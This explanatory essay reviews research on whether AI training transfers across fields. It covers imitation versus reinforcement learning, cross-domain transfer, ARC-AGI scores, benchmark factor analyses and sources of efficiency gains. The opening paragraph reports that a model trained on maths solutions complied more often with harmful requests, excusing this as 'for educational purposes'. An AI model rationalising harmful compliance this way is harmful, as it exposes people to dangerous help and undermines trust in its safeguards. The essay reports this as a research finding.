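The habit can also do harm. After training on long solutions to maths problems that had nothing to do with harmful requests, the model complied with such requests more often. It used excuses such as "for educational purposes" to justify complying in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before the training.

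### Does it matter how the model learns?

The first well-known experiments, from 2025, were less encouraging about the training method that Ren and colleagues used. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked answers. The experiments compared it with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on a card game and on finding the way through city streets. In the card game, the player has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. In training, every picture card was worth 10. In the test, jacks, queens and kings were worth 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions said so. With a queen, a two and two aces, for example, (10 + 1 + 1) × 2 is right under the training rule, and 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 under the test rule. In the street task, the model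 learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

| Task with changed rules (text version) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Street navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The drop to 1.3% suggests that the imitating model kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. But the test only covered new versions of the same task, so a model's success when a queen is worth 12 doesn't show that training on card games helps with anything else.

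Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether mathematical training improves a model's general abilities. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, and the other was rewarded for each correct final answer. They then tested both copies on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and medical questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in conversation.

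| Average score | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation taught the model nearly as much mathematics as reinforcement learning did, but more than halved its average score on tasks that need little reasoning. To find the cause, Huan and colleagues compared the words each copy chose. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original model's preferences in only 14 places, while the copy trained by imitation did so in 158. Many of the new words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", suit a long piece of mathematics but not a resignation email. Reinforcement learning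 changes the model less because it works on answers the model was already inclined to give, whereas imitation pulls the model towards someone else's way of writing on every subject.

These averages need careful reading because a test score also depends on whether the model gives its answer in a form the scoring program accepts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 1.1% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options after training to imitate maths solutions. Guessing would have earned about 10%, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result. Before this training, the model scored 9.2%, which was also no better than guessing, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised that to 45.7%. Some of that rise is probably skill carried over from mathematics, and some is just learning to present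 an answer.

Summary measures can mislead too. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average percentage gain on other tasks by its percentage gain in mathematics. On this index, a copy trained to imitate short solutions scored about nine times as high for transfer to other reasoning as the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though the imitating copy got worse on two of the four tests. Its score was high because it improved so little at mathematics and because the original model had scored only 10.7% on a planning test, which inflated the copy's percentage gain there.

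### What later experiments corrected

Ren and colleagues first repeated the imitation experiment, training the model on the maths solutions once, and got much the same result as Huan and colleagues. They then trained it on the same solutions eight times. Scores on many tests fell at first but ended higher than they had started. The score for following instructions, for example, ended at 68.9%, up from 64.2%. Early on, the model's answers were very long and full of dead ends, but they later became shorter and more often right. Huan and colleagues may therefore have stopped training too soon.

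More training was not enough by itself. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, even after eight passes. The model also had to be good enough to begin with. When Ren and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same maths solutions, it became long-winded without learning the method, and its scores rose little on any test and fell on some.

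Hou and colleagues noticed another unfairness in the usual comparison. A model in reinforcement learning typically makes several attempts at each problem (eight in their experiment), but researchers show the imitating model only one solution. When they gave the imitating model as many attempts to learn from as reinforcement learning had used (about 138,000, including failed ones), it did as well on general reasoning as the model trained by reinforcement learning. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from that model and 10% from a stronger one. The larger collection contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and they found that these became more useful on other tests as the collection grew. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about suitable data.

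This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In the mixture that worked best, nine tenths of the attempts came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the model trained by imitation was copying its results. Some of the new experiments also don't favour imitation. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its gains on four other maths tests came during the reinforcement learning stage.

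Reinforcement learning can also fail to generalise. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained with a standard version of reinforcement learning improved on one set of programming problems but did not keep their gains on other sets. Models trained with variants that learned mainly from failed programs did keep their gains. One plausible reason is that a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, while one that passes every test may still be wrong.

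### Which fields help which

In the Guru study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues extended the question from mathematics alone to six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and reading tables. They collected problems in each field, trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each, and tested every copy on all six.

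Cheng and colleagues found that a model got better at mathematics, programming and science after further training in any of the fields they studied. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless that training included them. They suggest that pretraining had covered the first three fields well, so almost any practice brought out abilities the model already had. Training in other fields also raised scores less on hard tests than on easy ones.

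Training on mathematics can carry over very little, even to puzzles that many people would call mathematical. In a zebra puzzle, you work out who lives where and owns what from clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house". Two models with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 1% or less on these puzzles. Guru-7B, which started from the same base model but was trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4%. The test gives credit for partly correct solutions, so scores this close to zero suggest that the maths models had trouble with the answer format as well as with the puzzles themselves.

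Studies disagree about which fields help most with others, even in the case of mathematics. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used the same six fields with smaller models and found mathematics among the least helpful sources. Practice with tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised it by 5.0. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most helpful of four fields, and training on SQL, a language for querying databases, slightly worsened the mathematics results. That paper reports guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than measured ones, so its figures are hard to compare with the others. The usefulness of a field probably depends a good deal on what the model has already learned.

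Training on one task may also fail to help with another that people see as similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) covers six tasks in which a small model has to deal with others. Training it to haggle over second-hand goods in one setting raised its score in another haggling task from 0.174 to 0.491. Training it to arrange appointments lowered its average score on the other five tasks, with large losses in haggling and job interviews. Perhaps a model that has learned to find a time that suits everyone concedes too easily on price.

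The widest transfer in any of these experiments came from training on ordinary conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on maths problems and rewarded for correct answers. Another was trained on chat prompts, and a reward model (a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored its replies without being given a correct solution.

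| Training | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practice in conversation improved mathematics almost as much as practice in mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where the copy trained on mathematics scored 14.3% and the copy trained on conversation scored 11.7%. Better formatting of answers explains little of the improvement. Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start.

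This result contradicts the critic's claim about transfer, but it does not fully support the general-method view either. A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from 5,000 chat prompts, even if a few of them involve calculation. Most of the gain in maths and programming appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which also suggests that the training brought out an ability the model had already acquired in pretraining. Conversation needed a different sort of improvement and gained far more from its own data.

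### Adding data for one field

Developers of large models usually train on a mix of fields, so they need to know whether adding data for one field makes the model worse at the others. When Cheng and colleagues combined all six of their datasets, the resulting model matched or beat each specialist in the specialist's own field. The mixture had six times as many problems in total but no more in any one field, so the other five datasets at least did no harm. Yin and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and replaced half of the maths problems with chat prompts, using the same reward model for both. The MATH500 score fell from 78.8% to 78.6%, and the conversation score rose by almost 20 points.

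Training on narrower data can lower a model's scores on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder maths problems in the training data, the score on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

The proportions of training data matter in pretraining as well. In *DAVINCI-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch and ran more than 200 smaller experiments on which data to use. They found that gains from different fields stop at different times, and that a model can train on a large share of data from one field without losing its other abilities as long as the mixture stays balanced. They began with general web text as 68% of the data and no question-and-answer material, and ended with question-and-answer material as 70%.

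Somebody has to watch each field and adjust its share of the training, though this is far less work than building a separate system for each field. Yang and colleagues' method automates part of it by checking, during training, whether problems from different fields push the model's parameters in similar directions. If a field's problems push in similar directions to those from other fields, practice in that field should help the others, so the method chooses it more often. This raised the average score by up to 2.8 points over a method that chose fields based only on where the model was currently learning.

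*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) set each field's share of the training data according to how quickly the model's errors in that field were shrinking. Four test scores rose by 1.8 to 3.8 points with no extra data. The paper is weak evidence about transfer, because Zhang worked with one small model and has not yet run the planned experiments on how the fields affect one another.

### Skill and the speed of learning

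All these experiments test skills that people had already trained into some model. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If one person learns to play decent chess in ten evenings and another in ten years, the first is the better learner, even though their games may look the same. AlphaZero needed 44 million games, so by Chollet's standard its victory over Stockfish is weak evidence of intelligence.

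This is close to what a general learner would have to show, and Chollet designed a test for it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, including counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

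For about five years, language models did badly on ARC puzzles. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, whose training included public ARC puzzles, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at 52 cents per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified the Gemini result.

Practice with the puzzles is not a sufficient explanation. Cheng and colleagues had also included ARC puzzles in the Guru training set, along with thousands of other logic puzzles, and their larger model still scored only 7.63%. But in their experiments, training in other fields hardly helped with ARC, so the test didn't simply measure a general ability that any practice would improve.

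### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to press buttons, see what happens and work out what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. People can solve every game. These are the best scores that the foundation has reported for AI systems:

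| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two rows are for the same model on the same day. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model. The other harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing its context, meaning the record of earlier moves and results that it can consult. What the model keeps in that record matters a great deal, because everything it knows about a game comes from what it has tried. The foundation treats the standard harness's 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it is the right one for measuring progress since March. Whether the other harness's 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do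 depends on whether the features are part of a general system, and would help equally with a week of office work, or are domain-specific tuning that OpenAI shaped around games like these.

The rise may reflect broad learning. The test games are not public, and a player who knows the format still has to discover the rules of each new game. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the model must have learned something about how to explore an unfamiliar one in few moves, because it could not do this by storing solutions.

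The argument that high scores come from preparation rests on results from March. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are supposed to measure how well a system handles novelty, yet mastering one helped very little with the other. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose sharply within six months, once every developer knew the format and could buy practice games or produce them in bulk. Scores on the earlier grid puzzles had risen in the same way, but more slowly. On this reading, companies train for one kind of puzzle after another, much as the critic imagined mathematicians working through a list of theorems.

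Chollet's definition would settle the matter, but we can't apply it. The score counts only the actions a system takes during the test and leaves out earlier practice, and outsiders don't know how much practice Astra had. The fairest figure would be a strong model's score on the first day of a new kind of test, before anyone had trained for it. The 0.50% from March comes closest, but it is from a model seven months older than Astra.

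## Do AI abilities rise together?

Outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on the largest commercial models, but they can compare those models' scores on public benchmarks. If AI progress meant solving many separate problems, a model's score in one field should poorly predict its score in another. *AI Cartography* (2026) represents this with a statistical model in which each benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability. In the opposite statistical model, one general ability accounts for all the correlations between benchmark scores.

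### From a table of scores to one number

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two benchmarks rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend.

The next step, principal component analysis, shows how much of the table a single number per model could reproduce. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

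Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7. Their total variance is 10, and since they are all alike, the first component gives each of them the same weight, 1/√10. The plain sum of the ten scores has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.7 = 73, because each benchmark contributes 1 and each of the 90 ordered pairs contributes 0.7. The weights reduce this by a factor of ten, to 7.3. The first component's share of the total variance is therefore

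(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73%

and each of the other nine components has 3%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all ten components would have 10%.

In a small table, some benchmarks correlate by chance, so researchers repeat the analysis on random tables of the same size. They usually keep only the components that are larger than the corresponding component in 95% of the random tables.

### A strong first component

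In an early study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance in the scores. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and the next two emphasised reasoning and programming.

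Three studies from 2026 also found a dominant first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every developer's models, so they aren't fully independent. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used scores from developers' reports and outside evaluations.

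| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Largest component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These results contradict the simplest version of the piecemeal view. Zhu also predicted models' scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents or dealing with a bank's customers. For each one, a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for about 77% of the variance. Using three components instead of the average raised this to 81%, though the gain disappeared with some prediction methods.

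AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the correlation is only slightly weaker when the benchmarks test different fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

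Researchers disagree more about how many further components there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than chance would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. A table with four maths benchmarks and one vision benchmark will make models look more uniform than a wider mix would.

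In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The larger share for language models doesn't mean they are more generally intelligent than people, because the tables include models released years apart, and later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed because both improve with age.

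Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score expected from a model's release date. Krakauer's first component then explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Zhu's first factor explained 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, but with so few models the true change could range from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points. So even among models of the same age, a model that is better in one field tends to be better in others.

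Krakauer thinks this general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released since late 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models, and the share stayed above 90% when he added models to the analysis one at a time.

He also found that after he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he took as a sign of hidden specialisation. This average is weak evidence, because with five benchmarks it would be about −0.25 whether or not models specialise. The first component is nearly an equal average of all five, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science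 (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

### One scale for all benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the general factor to measure progress over periods longer than any single benchmark lasts. Models from 2023 would score close to zero on today's hardest tests, and today's models would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. They assume that

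score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one half a unit below scores 27%.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. The gaps matter little as long as enough models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Since only the difference between capability and difficulty counts, they had to choose a zero point and a unit, which they took from WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language puzzles. Epoch AI's public index uses a more convenient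 scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

We can test whether abilities rise together by checking how well each model's index number reproduces its individual benchmark scores. A steady rise in the index isn't evidence of this, because the formula gives every model a single number whatever the data look like. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for 81% of the variance on average. That's a good fit, though it slightly overstates how well the index works, because the capabilities were estimated from these same scores.

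### The component called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number leaves out. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the studies above. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce.

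That second component gave high weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work by itself, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

One would expect this pattern if developers choose which abilities to improve. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted at repairing real software but worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

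But the second component is much smaller than the first, and Anthropic's weakness in mathematics did not last. By November 2026 the company was announcing proofs of famous conjectures alongside OpenAI. We can't tell from scores alone whether it had started to invest in mathematics or its models had become better at everything.

### Similar speeds, different levels

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated across models even when models are much worse at one than the other. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a maths test, and 2%, 4% and 6% on a test of using a computer. The correlation is exactly 1, but even the best model can barely use a computer. Principal component analysis doesn't measure such gaps, because rescaling the scores removes each benchmark's average and spread. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't be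 used to tell which field is advancing faster, because the method scales both to the level of the general index, according to Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*.

Comparing AI abilities across fields requires a unit that means the same in each. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human professionals take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and, with a different method, from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

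| Field | Time horizon of the best systems in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | not comparable | about 20 months |

If two fields double at the same rate, the one that is behind stays behind by the same factor. For example, if the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double every four months, then a year later they are 800 minutes and 16 minutes. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so computer use reaches any given level almost two years after software, which is about the delay METR found. Self-driving differs because its horizon doubles only every 20 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of 2.3 in two years, while a horizon that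 doubles every four months grows by a factor of 64.

The similar rates suggest that a common factor drives progress in all these fields. Self-driving may be an exception because Tesla's software is a separate system that has to run on a computer in the car, so it benefits less when language models improve.

But METR could study only fields that had suitable benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR pointed out that these benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also had too few fields with short time horizons to know whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate.

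The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later measured how well models carry out cyberattacks and related tasks by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for such tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this figure refers to tasks a model completes 80% of the time, with a limit on how much text it can process. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is the start of a faster trend.

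Cyber ability has therefore been growing at about the rate METR found for software. This only modestly supports the general-method view, because finding a flaw in a program and repairing one are closely related skills. The estimates are also too uncertain to show small differences between fields. For example, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

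A model's abilities often differ in level by much more than this uncertainty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls AI abilities "jagged" compared with people's, and says horizons for economically valuable tasks are likely to vary by several orders of magnitude. The same Gemini model that nearly mastered ARC's grid puzzles scored under 1% on ARC's video games. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from its own attempts, and reported that the models struggled.

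### Thomson's objection

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a common factor means. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same correlations would appear without a general intelligence if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests had some of those abilities in common.

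Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests then share 49 abilities on average, so their scores correlate at about 49/70 = 0.7. The first component of ten such tests accounts for about 73% of the variance, as it does for the ten benchmarks above, even though nobody in this example has general intelligence.

In AI, the small abilities might include understanding instructions, keeping track of a long text and checking an answer. Thomson's explanation would count against the idea that models have one underlying ability. It would count less against the general-method view, because improving one of the small abilities would still raise scores on every test that uses it.

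Differences in funding are a bigger problem for the general-method view, because a rich company can hire a separate team for every field. If richer developers have better teams in every field, developers' scores will correlate strongly across fields, even if nothing one team learns helps another. Epoch calls this the "contingent" world. Benchmark scores look much the same there as in what Epoch calls a "deep" world, where one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks.

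Adjusting for release date doesn't solve this, because some developers are richer than others at any given time. Researchers can also adjust for model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that scores on 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. So size explains part of the common factor, which is consistent with both views. A larger model may be better at everything because scale is a general method, or because a company that can afford a larger model can also afford more preparation in each field.

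Ruan and colleagues have better evidence for telling these possibilities apart. Their 77 models came from 21 families. A family is usually a set of models that one developer trains in different sizes with much the same recipe. Within a family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Any separate work the developer did on mathematics or law would usually have gone into the small models too, so it can't easily explain why the large ones were better in so many fields.

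This result supports the idea of one general method, but not necessarily of a single ability. A model that learns more from the same web pages could get better at law from the pages about law and at chemistry from the pages about chemistry, without progress in one field helping the other. The analysis also covered only pretrained models from 2024 and earlier. Developers now put far more work into post-training, where they can choose which fields to improve.

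### Skills that nobody targeted

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that was not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general component. In a deep world, the models with the highest ECI should also do best on the new test, while in a contingent world their order should be close to random because no developer had trained models for the skill.

If models with a higher ECI consistently did better on EBR-bench, that would be evidence for a common ability, even if every model scored poorly. High scores would not support the idea if the models' ranking on the benchmark were unrelated to their ECI.

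Such a test is hard to find because outsiders can't be sure that a skill is new to a model. Epoch also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make unusual skills look less related to the general component than they are. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing a set of unusual tasks before seeing any scores, and then publishing all the results.

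Another approach is to give every model the same preparation before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with two benchmarks of maths word problems on which models ranked quite differently. After each model had practised on the benchmark it was about to take, the two rankings agreed much better. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in familiarity with the tests, not in mathematical ability. The two benchmarks are very similar, so a stronger test would use fields as far apart as contract law and visual puzzles. If the rankings still disagreed after equal practice, the models would have separate strengths that familiarity with the tests does not explain.

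The most direct test would be to track a field that a developer has neglected. Suppose Anthropic spent nothing on vision for two years. If its models' vision scores rose anyway, in step with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the gain could not have come from separate work on vision. If vision scores stayed flat until the company hired a vision team, that would suggest each field needs its own investment. In controlled training experiments, skills carry over between some fields much more than others, which suggests an answer somewhere in between. To run the test on commercial models, researchers would need the companies' records of spending on each field.

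## What produced the recent gains?

Even without the companies' accounts, researchers can study what caused recent progress by changing one ingredient of a model at a time. Some ingredients, most clearly compute, improve nearly everything a model does. Better network designs and training methods usually do too. Other ingredients help in one field. Examples are worked answers by accountants, practice tasks that a program can grade, and software that lets a model operate a spreadsheet.

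| Ingredient | Where it helps | How to estimate its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Nearly everywhere | Train the same design at several sizes |
| Network design and training methods | Nearly everywhere | Put an old component back and see how much more compute the model needs |
| Choice of web text | Mostly everywhere | Train the same model on old and new collections |
| Expert data and practice tasks | Mainly in one field | Train with and without them, then test inside and outside the field |
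| Tools and harness | Depends on the tool | Give the same model different software |

Gains in efficiency multiply, so researchers usually use logarithms to work out each source's share. If a new design makes training 10 times as efficient and new data makes it another 100 times as efficient, training becomes 1,000 times as efficient overall. That is three factors of ten, one from the design and two from the data, so the design counts for a third of the gain and the data for two thirds.

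### How much less compute the same result takes

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. People call this algorithmic progress, but the estimate covers every improvement other than more compute, including better data.

Ho has since become more cautious. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he compares estimates from several studies, and their error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One approach fits a line through models that reached the same level of performance with less and less compute, but so few models are suitable that one such line implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year. Ho's own estimate used a formula that assumes every company's methods are equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this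 could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given result falls about tenfold each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He finds the implications odd, because DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and at that rate should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have broadly similar designs.

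### Two changes that grew with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small language models. They replaced components, such as the method for marking word order or the rule for adjusting the network's numbers, with older equivalents and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the full modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. Estimates from other studies for three changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

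The researchers suspected that the rest of the gains appear only in large models, so they compared two kinds of network at several sizes. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual design for language before 2017, processes a text in order and keeps a running summary. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can draw directly on any earlier part of the text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

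A gap that widens like this can become very large. Suppose each further step in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by 100 for one design and by 50 for the other. If both start out needing the same compute, the second design is twice as efficient after one step and 32 times as efficient after five.

The other change whose effect grew with scale was in how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan, recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

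Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Both large changes came from general methods. Google researchers introduced the Transformer for translation in 2017, and people now use it for programming, law and protein folding.

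The study also suggests that some of what people call algorithmic progress is growth in compute. The efficiency of successive modern models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because developers keep training larger models. The same models are always about twice as efficient as a plain Transformer, so the growth rate by that measure is zero. The factor of two comes from mixture of experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.

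These estimates rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, under a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. An earlier version of the study put the total gain above 20,000 at a somewhat larger scale, so the figure is sensitive to how the researchers fit the curves. The researchers also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, since the field has spent years learning to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Their breakdown ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

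### What the small improvements do

Others describe progress as the sum of many small improvements. Sam Altman of OpenAI explained the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3 this way, and Hanson expected progress to happen like this. In the breakdown above, the small changes account for only about an eighth of the gain, but counting arithmetic operations misses much of their value. Some stop training from breaking down when a network is very large, and others, such as FlashAttention, make the calculation faster without reducing the number of operations.

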